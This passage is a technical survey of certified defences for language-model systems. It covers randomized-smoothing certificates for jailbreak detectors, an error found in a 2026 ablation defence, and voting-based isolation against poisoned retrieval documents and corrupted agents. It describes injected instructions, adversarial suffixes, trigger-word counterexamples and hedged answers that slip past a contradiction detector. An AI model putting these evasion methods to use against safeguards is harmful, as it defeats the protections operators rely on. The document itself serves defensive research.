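On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Levine and Feizi kept 45 pixels and certified robustness to a median of 8 changed pixels. Here $h$ is 0.62, so the classifier has to recognise the digit in about 88% of the ablated images. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) notes that Jia and colleagues later obtained a tighter certificate for the same noise with a more complicated analysis.

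Token positions in a sentence can be treated like pixels in an image, so hiding tokens is a natural form of noise for text. A defender might also want to replace tokens or corrupt the text in some other way. Chen and colleagues give one procedure that works for all of these choices, even though each might seem to need its own proof.

### Filling a knapsack

Let $f(z)$ be the request detector's score for a noisy text $z$, with 1 for "harmful", 0 for "harmless" and values in between for a detector that is unsure. The smoothed score is the average over noisy copies,

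$$g(x) = \sum_z f(z)\,p(z \mid x),$$

where $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the noise turns the prompt $x$ into $z$. On the original prompt this average is $p_A$. If the attacker submits $x'$, the detector's score for each noisy text stays the same, but the probability of each text changes from $p(z \mid x)$ to $p(z \mid x')$.

The defender knows both sets of probabilities for any attack they want to consider. They don't know $f$ in any detail, only its average on the original prompt. So they look for the function $f'$ that has this average and gives the lowest score under attack:

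$$p_{\text{adv}} = \min_{f'} \sum_z f'(z)\,p(z \mid x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_z f'(z)\,p(z \mid x) = p_A,\quad 0 \le f'(z) \le 1.$$

Chen and colleagues observe that this is a knapsack problem, a standard exercise in which someone fills a bag of fixed capacity with the best available items. Here every noisy text is an item. Its weight is its probability under the original prompt, and its cost is its probability under the attacked prompt. The bag must hold a total weight of exactly $p_A$ at the lowest possible cost. The solution takes four steps:

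1. For each noisy text, calculate the likelihood ratio $p(z \mid x')/p(z \mid x)$.
2. Sort the texts from the lowest ratio to the highest. Those at the front are common under the original prompt and rare under the attacked one.
3. Go through the list giving each text a score of 1 until the total weight reaches $p_A$. The last text may need a score between 0 and 1 to fill the bag exactly.
4. Add up the costs of the chosen texts. The total is $p_{\text{adv}}$.

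Suppose, for example, that the noise can produce only three texts, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the original prompt and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 under the attacked one. The ratios of attacked to original probability are then 0.2, 1 and 3. If $p_A = 0.7$, the solution includes all of the first text, which adds 0.1 to the detector's average on the attacked prompt, and two thirds of the second, which adds 0.2. A detector that averages 0.7 on the original prompt could therefore average as little as 0.3 on the attacked one.

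The order is optimal because any other choice could be improved. Suppose a function gives a positive score to a text with a high ratio while a text with a lower ratio is still below the maximum score. Shifting a little weight from the first text to the second would keep the average at $p_A$ and reduce the quantity being minimized.

The same construction shows why no one can obtain a better bound from $p_A$ alone. Step 3 produces a complete function that has the observed clean average and whose average under attack equals the bound exactly. The defender can't rule out that the real detector is this function, and a higher guarantee would be false for it. To improve the bound, the defender has to learn more about the detector. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring its average on several related prompts or proving a limit on how sharply its score can change. If every score is exactly 0 or 1,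 the items become indivisible and the bound may rise, but the exact calculation is generally too large for language models, so their experiments use the fractional version.

For the kinds of text noise that they study, the answer depends only on how many tokens the attacker changed, so the defender doesn't have to search through all possible attacks. Because the bound never falls when $p_A$ rises, the defender can use a lower confidence bound for $p_A$ and still have a valid certificate. With Gaussian noise, sorting by likelihood ratio produces the flat boundary of Cohen and colleagues, and the four steps give their formula.

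### The masking certificate

The simplest way for the defender to add noise to text is to replace each token with a mask symbol, independently with probability $\beta$. The number of visible tokens therefore varies from copy to copy, whereas Levine and Feizi keep a fixed number of pixels.

Suppose the attacker has changed $d$ tokens. The noisy copies of the original prompt then form two groups:

- With probability $\beta^d$, the masks cover all $d$ changed positions. The attacked prompt produces each of these texts with the same probability as the original does, so the ratio is 1.
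- With probability $1-\beta^d$, at least one of the original tokens at those positions is still visible. The attacked prompt can never produce such a text, so the ratio is 0.

The knapsack takes the second group first because it costs nothing. If $p_A$ is no larger than $1-\beta^d$, this group fills the whole bag and the detector's score under attack could be zero. Otherwise the rest of the weight comes from the first group, where each unit of weight costs one unit. This gives

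$$p_{\text{adv}} \ge p_A - (1-\beta^d).$$

If the detector flags 95% of copies in which nine out of ten tokens are hidden, then $p_A = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.9$. After five changed tokens, $\beta^d$ is 0.590 and the guaranteed score is 0.540, which is still a majority. After six, the guaranteed score is 0.481, so the certified radius for a majority vote is five tokens. With $\beta = 0.25$ and the same $p_A$, a single changed token lowers the guaranteed score to $0.95 - 0.75 = 0.20$, so the certificate covers no changes.

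A better detector would not fix the second case. Even if it flags every noisy copy of the original, so that $p_A = 1$, the formula guarantees a flagging probability of only $\beta^d$ under attack. A majority certificate for even one changed token therefore requires hiding more than half of the prompt on average. But with $\beta = 0.9$, a typical copy of a 20-token request shows only two tokens, too few for most detectors to recognise a harmful request. The operator has to mask enough to hide the attack while leaving enough of the request visible for the detector to recognise it.

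Researchers still use this approach on newer types of model. *CertMoE* (2026) masks a fixed share of the tokens to certify mixture-of-experts language models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks.

### Replacing tokens instead of masking them

The defender can also replace each token with a different one, drawn at random from the vocabulary $V$, with probability $\beta$. Any particular replacement has probability $\alpha = \beta/(|V|-1)$. Unlike a masked text, a text with random replacements could always have come from either prompt, although one prompt may be far less likely to have produced it.

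If the attacker has changed one token, the noisy text can contain three things at that position. It contains the original token with probability $1-\beta$ under the original prompt and $\alpha$ under the attacked one. For the attacker's token these two probabilities change places. Every other token is equally likely under both prompts. For $d$ changed tokens, let $i$ be the number of those positions where the noisy text differs from the original, and $j$ the number where it differs from the attacked prompt. Chen and colleagues show that the likelihood ratio is

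$$\frac{p(z \mid x')}{p(z \mid x)} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}\right)^{j-i}.$$

They then group the texts by $i$ and $j$, count the total weight in each group and fill the knapsack as before.

The advantage of replacement over masking is clear when $p_A$ is exactly 1. Replacement noise can turn the original prompt into any text of the same length, so the detector must flag all of those texts, and no attack of that length can lower its score. With masking, a perfect clean score still guarantees only $\beta^d$. The advantage is hard to use, however, because no finite number of runs can prove that $p_A$ is exactly 1.

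Chen and colleagues prove that replacement gives a certified radius at least as large as masking does when both have the same $p_A$, decision threshold and $\beta$, provided $\beta$ is at most $1-1/|V|$. Their proof converts masked text into text with random replacements by filling the masks with random tokens and randomly redrawing a small share of the visible ones. With the right share, the result has exactly the same distribution as text produced by replacement noise. The conversion doesn't use the original prompt, so the replaced text cannot carry more information than the masked text about which prompt it came from. The worst-case detector therefore cannot distinguish the two prompts any better under replacement than under masking.

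The advantage of replacement over masking shrinks as the vocabulary grows, because a random replacement becomes less likely to match the attacker's token. Chen and colleagues calculated radii for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens at two noise levels and six values of $p_A$. The two methods gave different radii in only one of the twelve comparisons. At $\beta = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.93754$, replacement certified two tokens, while masking certified one because $p_A$ was just below the value required for masking to certify two.

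Real detectors seldom reach the same $p_A$ under masking and random replacement. A mask shows where a word is missing, while random replacement does not mark which words were changed. Replacement can therefore give smaller certificates even when its theorem gives a stronger guarantee at the same $p_A$.

### Certified radii on AdvBench

Chen and colleagues applied both certificates to 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection used to test safety measures. They turned four language models into detectors by telling each to answer only "safe" or "unsafe". For the main test they set $\beta = 0.1$ and drew a million noisy copies of each request. Each request has its own certificate, which holds with 99% confidence.

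Before the detector read a noisy copy, a separate model trained to restore corrupted text tried to repair it. The repair step counts as part of the base function, so a poor repair can reduce the radius but can't invalidate the certificate. In one example, a request about how to "hack into" a corporate network became, after noise and repair, a request about how to "log into" it. The detector has nothing harmful to flag in such a copy, so the copy lowers $p_A$.

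The detectors in this experiment flag a request if its smoothed score reaches a threshold $\tau$ of $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, or about 46 harmful verdicts per million copies. A majority vote could not give a certificate, because with $\beta = 0.1$ the highest score masking can guarantee is 0.1 after one changed token and 0.01 after two. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using ordinary prompts. If a detector flags none of 100,000 noisy copies of a prompt, its true rate of false alarms on that prompt is below $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ with 99% confidence.

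With this rule, masking certifies $d$ changed tokens if

$$p_A \ge 1 - \beta^d + \tau.$$

The detector must therefore flag slightly more than 90% of the noisy copies to certify one token, 99% for two and 99.9% for three. The largest possible radius is four, because $0.1^5$ is smaller than the threshold. Chen and colleagues report these average radii:

| Detector | Masking | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
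| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

These certificates typically cover only one or two changed tokens, while the attacks that Chen and colleagues ran against complete systems added 20. The radii also depend on the unusual threshold and fall to zero if it rises to 0.1. However, AdvBench requests are short, and Chen and colleagues estimate that changing about three tokens is enough to remove the harmful meaning of an average request.

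With masking and the Llama-3-8B detector, adding noise reduced the average radius from 1.82 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 0.94 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.12 at $\beta = 0.9$. Under the formula, heavy masking increases the radius only if $p_A$ stays high, and on these requests it did not. The five-token majority certificate calculated above for $\beta = 0.9$ is therefore far larger than this detector can support.

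The masking radius depends heavily on how much evidence survives the noise. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times within the prompt, the average radius at $\beta = 0.25$ rose from 1.44 to 6.84, because the noise was much less likely to hide every copy of an important word. At $\beta = 0.1$ the average reached only 3.88, just under the limit of four. They caution that repeated requests may not behave like naturally long ones.

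The choice of repair model had a similarly large effect. The average radius for the Llama-3-8B detector at $\beta = 0.1$ was 2.76 when GPT-4o repaired the masked text, but zero when Vicuna or Llama-3 did, because these smaller models often failed to follow the instructions and produced irrelevant text.

### What the padded-suffix setting covers

Chen and colleagues also report much larger radii, 6.57 tokens for masking and 6.41 for replacement, in a setting meant to represent attacks that add a suffix. The detector is Llama-3-8B with $\beta = 0.25$ and the same threshold. The defender prepares each prompt as follows:

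1. Keep the first 10 tokens of the request as a fixed prefix, with no noise.
2. Add 20 repetitions of a padding string to the end of the request.
3. Apply noise to everything after the prefix, which includes the rest of the request as well as the padding.

The noise covers the rest of the request because the defender cannot tell where the user's text ends and the attacker's begins. The certificate proves that the detector will still flag the request after any substitutions, up to the certified number, in the tokens after the prefix. It assumes that the first 10 tokens are unchanged and that the total length stays the same, so it does not cover insertions or deletions. A radius of 6 does not mean that the system withstands any six-token suffix.

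The radii are large largely because the prefix is protected. AdvBench requests are short, so the first 10 tokens often contain most of the harmful request, and the detector receives them intact in every noisy copy. This keeps $p_A$ close to 1. The radius then depends mainly on the defender's settings, because certifying a radius of $d$ requires $\beta^d \ge \tau$ even with perfect detection. For masking, this limits the radius to 4 tokens at $\beta = 0.1$, 7 at $\beta = 0.25$ and 14 at $\beta = 0.5$. The reported averages are close to these limits, at 3.87, 6.57 and 12.35.

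At $\beta = 1$ the defender masks everything after the prefix, so the detector reads only the first 10 tokens. Nothing later in the prompt can affect it, which makes the radius infinite. Chen and colleagues warn that such a result is misleading, since a short suffix can legitimately change what a request means. A larger radius in this setting partly reflects how much of the prompt the detector ignores.

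### The stratified ablation defence of February 2026

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports far larger certificates without such a low threshold. The defence divides the prompt into a fixed structure, such as the operator's instructions and the formatting around the user's message, and a payload that the attacker can change. The model always sees the whole structure but only a random subset of the payload. The defence hides the other payload tokens by stopping the model from attending to them, which leaves the positions of the remaining tokens unchanged. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote between refusing and complying.

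Standard models handle such incomplete prompts badly, so Cheng and colleagues fine-tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make safety decisions with part of the payload missing. This is a sensible way to raise $p_A$, and Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images for the same reason. With 70% of the payload visible, Cheng and colleagues report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against one attack method. But with that much visible, the masking formula gives no majority certificate for even one changed token.

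The difference comes from an error in the theorem. Let $h$ again be the probability that all the changed tokens are hidden, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of the leading answer and the runner-up. The proof correctly argues that an attack can lower $p_A$ by at most $1-h$ and raise $p_B$ by at most $1-h$. The leading answer is therefore safe if

$$p_A - p_B > 2 - 2h,$$

which agrees with Levine and Feizi's condition. But the theorem and the algorithm use $p_A - p_B > 1 - 2h$, a much weaker requirement, and the proof gives no reason for the change.

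A model that refuses every harmful request unless a certain trigger word is visible shows that the weaker condition is not enough. The original request doesn't contain the trigger, so the model refuses every copy and the margin $p_A - p_B$ is 1. With 70% of the payload visible, a single changed token is hidden with probability 0.3, so the theorem requires a margin above 0.4 and certifies the refusal. But if the attacker replaces one token with the trigger, the model complies with the 70% of copies where the trigger is visible, and the vote changes. Cheng and colleagues describe a model of this kind when they argue that their bound is tight.

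Since a margin can never exceed 1, the correct condition requires $h$ to be greater than one half. For one changed token this means hiding more than half of the payload. The largest radius that the proof can support, even for a model that never errs on the original prompt, is therefore much smaller than the reported figures. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects:

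| Share of payload visible | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof can support | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

Some reported radii are too large even for the mistaken, weaker condition. Cheng and colleagues use 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence. Even if every sample gives the same answer, the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.99993. With 70% of the payload visible, that condition then allows at most seven changed tokens, fewer than the reported median of 8 and average of 14.6.

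Other claims go beyond the theorem. The threat model includes insertions and deletions, but the proof compares the two prompts position by position and applies only to substitutions in a payload of fixed length. Cheng and colleagues call the certificate deterministic, although it depends on random samples and inherits their 0.1% error rate.

With 70% of the payload visible, the defence reduced the success rate of an automated search for harmful suffixes from 84.2% to 1.2%. This result is empirical and does not rely on the theorem. The defence may therefore be useful, but the result does not certify robustness to even one changed token at that setting. To certify robustness to as many as six, the operator would have to hide 90% of the payload, which lowers MMLU accuracy to 34.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

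## The view that votes should be isolated so an attacker reaches only a few

Masking certificates cover few changes because most noisy copies still contain some of the attacker's text. Isolation limits how many votes can depend on that text. It suits systems that read several separate sources, such as a search assistant that consults ten web pages. If the model answers once from each page, an attacker who controls two pages can change at most two answers. The other eight runs never include the attacker's text, so its length and wording don't affect them.

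Isolating votes does little for the request detector, which reads a single message. The attacker writes the whole message, so they can influence every vote.

### Counting the votes an attacker can change

Suppose a system reads $k$ documents, each document influences exactly one vote, and the attacker controls at most $k'$ of them. Let $n_A$ be the number of votes for the winning answer and $n_B$ the number for its closest rival. A corrupted document can take one vote from A and give it to B, which narrows the margin by two. At worst the counts become $n_A - k'$ and $n_B + k'$, so A still wins if

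$$n_A - n_B > 2k'.$$

Suppose ten documents on the world's highest mountain produce seven votes for Everest, two for K2 and one for Kilimanjaro, a margin of five. An attacker who rewrites two documents can at most narrow Everest's lead to 5 to 4, so Everest still wins, but rewriting three could give K2 a 5 to 4 win. The certified radius is therefore two documents. If the model always gives the same answer to the same document, this certificate is exact and needs no confidence level.

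An attacker who can only add pages to the search results has less power. The defender knows that $k'$ new pages will push the $k'$ lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten, so the winning answer only needs to lead by more than $k'$ votes among the remaining $k-k'$ pages. If the three lowest-ranked pages voted for K2 and Kilimanjaro, the other seven all voted for Everest, so the result survives three injected pages.

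The $2k'$ rule is more useful in a live system, where some documents may already be corrupt. If at most $k'$ documents are corrupt, an observed margin above $2k'$ proves that clean versions would have produced the same winner. The weaker rule assumes the documents start clean, so it mainly suits testing.

### Partitioned training data

Vote counting of this kind was already a defence against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples used to train a model. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate partitions, trains one classifier on each, and takes a vote. A hash function, a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself, assigns each example to a partition. Adding or removing an example affects one partition and therefore at most one vote, so the prediction stays the same if the number of such changes is less than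 about half the vote margin. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the new version may fall in a different partition.

On MNIST, at least half of the test images had certificates against more than 500 inserted training images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, the number was nine. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later extended the method by reusing each example in a controlled way. Further gains may be limited. If a conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner already tolerates the largest possible number of poisoned examples, up to a constant factor.

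### RobustRAG

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems search for documents relevant to a question and place them in the model's prompt. An ordinary RAG system puts all of them in one prompt, where a single malicious page can control the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG to prevent this. RobustRAG splits the retrieved documents into groups of consecutive search results, and the model answers from each group separately. In the main experiments, each group contains one document.

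For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG counts votes as above. Free-form answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings. Xiang and colleagues offer two solutions. The first, keyword aggregation, has four steps:

1. The model answers from each group, or replies "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant.
2. The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a keyword within an answer has no effect.
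3. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches $\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$, where $n$ is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings.
4. The model writes a final answer from the surviving keywords, without the documents.

To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues start with the clean documents that would remain after an injection and count the keywords in their answers. If $j$ malicious documents produce an answer, the threshold is $\mu_j = \min(\alpha(n+j), \beta)$, where $n$ now counts only the clean answers. A keyword with a clean count of at least $\mu_j$ always survives, because the attacker cannot lower its count. A keyword with a clean count below $\mu_j - j$ never survives. The attacker decides whether those in between survive. The procedure tries every combination of these undecided keywords, for every $j$ up to $k'$, and runs the model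 on each resulting list. The certified score is the lowest score that any of these final answers receives against the reference answer. If there are more than 15 undecided keywords, the procedure skips this search and records a score of zero.

For short answers, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 3. With nine clean answers and one malicious answer, the threshold is two, so a keyword found in at least two clean answers stays on the list whatever the malicious answer contains. If a keyword appears in only one clean answer, the attacker can decide whether it stays. If "Fuji" appears in no clean answer, the malicious document cannot get it onto the list.

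The proof requires $\mu_j$ to be greater than $j$, but the published algorithm does not check this. Otherwise, a keyword that appears only in malicious answers can survive, and the algorithm would miss it because it tries only keywords found in clean answers. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and one malicious answer, the proof holds only if at least five clean documents yield an answer.

Keyword lists work badly for long responses, so the second solution, decoding aggregation, combines the groups one token at a time. The model computes next-token probabilities from each group, and the system adds them up. If the gap between the two highest totals exceeds a threshold $\eta$, the system writes the leading token. Otherwise it writes the token the model would choose without any documents. A malicious document can add at most 1 to any total, so $k'$ of them can change the gap by at most $k'$.

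Let $g$ be the gap that the clean documents produce. With $\eta = 4$ and one malicious document, there are three cases:

- If $g > 5$, the system always writes the leading token.
- If $3 < g \le 5$, the attacker may be able to choose between the leading token and the no-document token.
- If $0 < g \le 3$, the system always writes the no-document token.

The certification procedure follows both branches whenever the attacker has a choice. This produces a tree of possible responses, and the certified score is the score of the worst one. With $\eta = 0$ there is no fallback, and certification fails as soon as a gap is no larger than $k'$.

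### Certified and measured results for RobustRAG

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each question-answering dataset, with ten Google results per question and one injected document. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, keyword aggregation with the small open model Mistral-7B answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38%. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly without an attack and had no certificates. On a multiple-choice version, RobustRAG reached 81% accuracy without an attack and 71% certified accuracy, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in combining free-form answers.

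These certificates establish more than the smoothing certificates do, because a question counts as certified only if every possible answer contains the reference answer from an answer key. An operator cannot compute this score for a new question, because there is no answer key for it.

Xiang and colleagues also ran two real attacks. One placed a malicious instruction in a document, and the other inserted false information. On RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, the share of questions on which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer fell as follows:

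| Defence | Malicious instruction | False information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66% | 80% |
| Keyword aggregation | 15% | 15% |
| Decoding aggregation | 5% | 11% |

Keyword aggregation remained 72% accurate under both attacks. If all the certificates are valid, its worst-case accuracy on these questions is between 38% and 72%.

Protecting long answers reduced their quality more than protecting short ones. On a biography-writing task, decoding aggregation with $\eta = 4$ had a certified score of 51.2 out of 100 and a clean score of 63.4, compared with 78.4 for ordinary RAG. With $\eta = 1$ the clean score rose to 71.2, but the tree sometimes had so many branches that Xiang and colleagues scored only a random sample of 100 responses. The worst response in that sample can be better than the worst in the full tree, so the worst-case scores for that setting are estimates, not certificates.

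### ReliabilityRAG and the contradiction graph

A list of keywords discards most of what the documents contain. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use isolated answers only to decide which documents to trust, then let the model read the trusted ones together. The system works as follows:

1. The model answers from each document separately. The system drops documents that lead to "I don't know".
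2. A second model, trained to recognise contradictions between statements, compares every pair of answers.
3. The system builds a contradiction graph, in which each document is a point and a line joins any two whose answers contradict each other.
4. It finds the maximum independent set, the largest set of documents with no lines between them. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents, so documents 1, 2 and 3 would beat 1, 2 and 5.
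5. The model answers the question from the selected documents.

Search rank is useful because search engines have long fought attempts to manipulate their results, so the first position is usually harder for an attacker to reach than the tenth.

With a perfect contradiction detector, the method selects exactly the clean documents whenever they are a majority. The clean documents agree with one another, so they form an independent set of size $k-k'$. An independent set that includes a malicious document must exclude all the clean ones, so it has at most $k'$ documents.

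Shen and colleagues also prove a result for an imperfect detector. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the chance that it reports a contradiction between two clean answers, $\varepsilon_2$ the chance that it misses one between a clean and a malicious answer, and $m = k-k'$ the number of clean documents. Suppose at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and

$$\varepsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m}, \qquad \varepsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m - 1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m},$$

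for some constants $\mu$ between 0 and ½ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The chance of selecting a malicious document then shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows, once $k$ is large enough.

These limits are hard to meet. With eight clean documents and $\mu = 1/4$, $\varepsilon_1$ must be below 3.1% and $\varepsilon_2$ below about 23%. $\varepsilon_1$ cannot exceed 6.25% for any $\mu$, and the limit tightens as the number of documents grows. The detector that Shen and colleagues used is wrong on about 9% of ordinary benchmark pairs and 30% of deliberately difficult ones, although these figures include errors other than false contradictions. In their simulations, however, with $\varepsilon_1$ at 5% and $\varepsilon_2$ at 20% or 40%, the selection almost never included a malicious document until about three of ten, or seven of twenty, were malicious.

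A more serious weakness is that the proof assumes the detector's errors are independent. If a malicious document leads the model to answer "Everest or Fuji", the detector will rarely flag a contradiction with "Everest", so it is likely to miss all the contradictions together. Shen and colleagues tested this attack on a version of their system for 50 documents, which answers from 20 random samples of two documents and favours higher-ranked documents. When the malicious document was ranked first, it entered the final selection on 72.4% of questions, against 61.4% for a simpler attack. Accuracy did not fall, because the model often answered "Everest" when it was given the hedged answer alongside clean documents.

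The theorem for this sampling version seems to guarantee much more. If malicious documents have a tenth of the sampling weight, at least half of the 20 samples are clean with probability 97.9%. The top-ranked document had about that weight in the experiment. But many retrieved documents are irrelevant, and after the system drops them, a malicious one can make up a much larger share of those left.

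ReliabilityRAG's guarantee therefore depends on how a detector behaves on text that the attacker writes, whereas the vote-counting certificate holds for any text. Its measured results are nevertheless better than RobustRAG's. These are scores with one malicious instruction among ten documents, as graded by GPT-4o:

| Task and model | System | No attack | Attack in document 1 | Attack in document 10 |
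|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B | Ordinary RAG | 64 | 49 | 12 |
| | RobustRAG (keywords) | 56 | 53 | 55 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 68 | 60 |
| Biographies, GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary RAG | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| | RobustRAG (keywords) | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

RobustRAG's scores differ from those that Xiang and colleagues report partly because Shen and colleagues re-ranked the documents and used a different grader.

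### When each vote comes from sampled reasoning

RobustRAG's certificates rely on greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so an unchanged document always gives the same vote. If the model samples its reasoning instead, document $i$ leads to answer $a$ with some probability $p_i(a)$. Even votes the attacker cannot reach may then differ between the defender's test and the attack.

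With isolation, an attack still leaves the prompt for each untouched document unchanged, so $p_i(a)$ also stays the same. But when each document's vote is sampled only once, the correct answer wins only with some probability. Suppose each of ten documents leads to the correct answer 80% of the time and to the same wrong answer otherwise. If one corrupted document always votes for the wrong answer, the correct answer needs six votes from the other nine, which happens with probability 91.4%. With three corrupted documents, it needs six votes from seven, and the probability falls to 57.7%. Under greedy decoding, if every clean document gave the correct answer, that answer would win 9 to 1 in the first case and 7 to 3 in the second.

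One remedy is to fix the seed, the number from which software generates its random draws. Levine and Feizi faced a similar problem because training a neural network is random, and they used each partition's number as its seed. In a RAG system, the seed should come from the document's own text, since an injected page can change the positions of the others. The vote-counting certificate then holds exactly, as long as the hardware and software always reproduce the same output. The seeds don't have to be secret, because the certificate already assumes that corrupted documents vote in the worst possible way. However, the certificate covers only one set of draws, which may be unlucky.

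Alternatively, the defender can sample each document many times and use the mode of its answers as its vote. The Martingale Majority Certificate can establish each mode, but the defender must split the accepted error among the documents. With ten documents and a total error of 5%, each gets 0.5%. A document whose top two answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.2 then needs about 53 runs instead of 30, so ten such documents need about 530. The defender must count any document without a certified mode as a vote for the rival. The deployed system must also find the modes again during an attack, which adds another chance of error.

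The defender could also add up the answer probabilities instead of identifying modes. Let $G$ be the total over all documents of $p_i(A) - p_i(B)$. A corrupted document can lower $G$ by at most 2, so A keeps the higher total if $G > 2k'$. With $n$ runs per document, two possible answers fixed in advance and an observed gap $\hat G$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$G \ge \hat G - \sqrt{\frac{2k\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}} \quad \text{with confidence } 1-\alpha,$$

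where $\alpha$ is now the accepted error rate. For ten documents, 100 runs each and 95% confidence, the correction is 0.77. An observed gap above 2.77 therefore certifies the result against one corrupted document.

In all these schemes, more runs reduce sampling error but do not reduce the share of votes an attacker controls. A hundred runs on each of ten documents produce 1,000 votes, and an attacker with two documents controls 200 of them.

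### Committees with corrupted members

The votes can also come from different models or agents, some of which an attacker may control. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, prove that if at most $f$ members are corrupt and the winner leads by more than $f$ votes, it is also the most common choice among the members that aren't corrupt. At most $f$ of the winner's votes can come from corrupt members, so removing them cannot erase its lead. The required margin is smaller than $2k'$ because the claim concerns only the votes of the other members, not how the corrupt members would have voted if they had been sound.

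Xu and colleagues found that their protocol lacked this protection. In one test, five of eight uncorrupted agents said the evidence for a claim was insufficient, and three said it supported the claim. Two corrupted agents also voted "support", creating a 5–5 tie. The published tie-breaking rule favoured "support", so the protocol issued a valid certificate for the minority view. Xu and colleagues now require a lead of at least one vote, which removed the failure in their tests. With two corrupted agents, however, a guarantee needs a lead of three. If the uncorrupted agents split 4–3–1, the corrupted pair could make the second-placed verdict win 5–4.

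A committee faces a different problem when the attacker writes a prompt that every member reads. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives a sufficient condition for a committee with an odd number of members $N$. If at least $\lceil N/2 \rceil$ members satisfy

$$f_i(x') = c \quad \text{for every } x' \in B(x),$$

then the majority vote returns $c$ throughout the perturbation set $B(x)$. The proof is short: these members are always a majority and always vote for $c$. They must agree on the verdict as well as being robust. In a committee of five, three robust members are not enough if two answer "harmful" and one answers "harmless", because the remaining two can decide the result. Each member of the majority also needs its own proof of robustness, for example from input noise.

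Maloyan distinguishes this theorem from the Condorcet jury theorem, which concerns accuracy. If five members err independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time. But an attack can make several members fail together. In Maloyan's tests, up to 62.6% of attacks transferred from one open model to another. A committee still reduced the attack success rate, from 73.8% against Gemma-3-4B alone to 19.3% against a committee of seven models.

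*RoPoLL* (2026) reports that correlations between model judges are typically between 0.3 and 0.7. At a correlation of 0.5, seven judges provide as much information as 1.75 independent ones. Correlation weakens the probability bound for the uncorrupted judges, but it does not change the limit on corrupted judges, who must remain below half.

### Questions that need several documents

Isolation fails when no single source contains the answer. Suppose a user asks where the director of a film was born. One page names the director and another gives the director's birthplace, but no isolated run reads both. ReliabilityRAG lets the model combine documents at the end, but may already have dropped both pages because each led to "I don't know". Xiang and colleagues suggest, as future work, breaking such questions into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each.

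Larger groups help the model combine information, but each corrupted document then affects more of the evidence. With groups of three, decoding aggregation recovered the seven points of clean accuracy it had lost on RealtimeQA, but its certified accuracy fell. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider every combination of a fixed number of documents and require more than half of these combinations to be clean. With ten documents, this condition allows up to four corrupted documents when each is used alone, two when they are combined in pairs, and only one when they are combined in threes. Their bound covers only how far the combined documents can shift in a numerical representation of meaning, and does not prove that the model's answer stays the same.

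### When the attacker controls a majority

RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when five of the ten documents are corrupt. Fewer corrupt documents may be enough in practice, because irrelevant documents contribute no votes for the correct answer. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, only 26% of the documents retrieved for RealtimeQA questions contained the answer, so three malicious pages could outnumber the useful ones in a typical set of ten. *RAGSentinel* (2026), a more recent filter for poisoned documents, likewise needs a clean majority for its guarantee. It also assumes that the attacker has no access to the model the filter uses to compare documents, although a certificate should ideally hold against an attacker who knows the whole defence.

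*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that no voting rule based only on final answers can avoid this limit if it treats all agents alike and all answers alike. If three of five agents give the correct answer and two corrupted ones give the same wrong answer, a useful rule must choose the correct answer more than half of the time. If the two answers are swapped, so that three corrupted agents outvote two sound ones, the pattern of votes is the same and the rule must choose the wrong answer more than half of the time.

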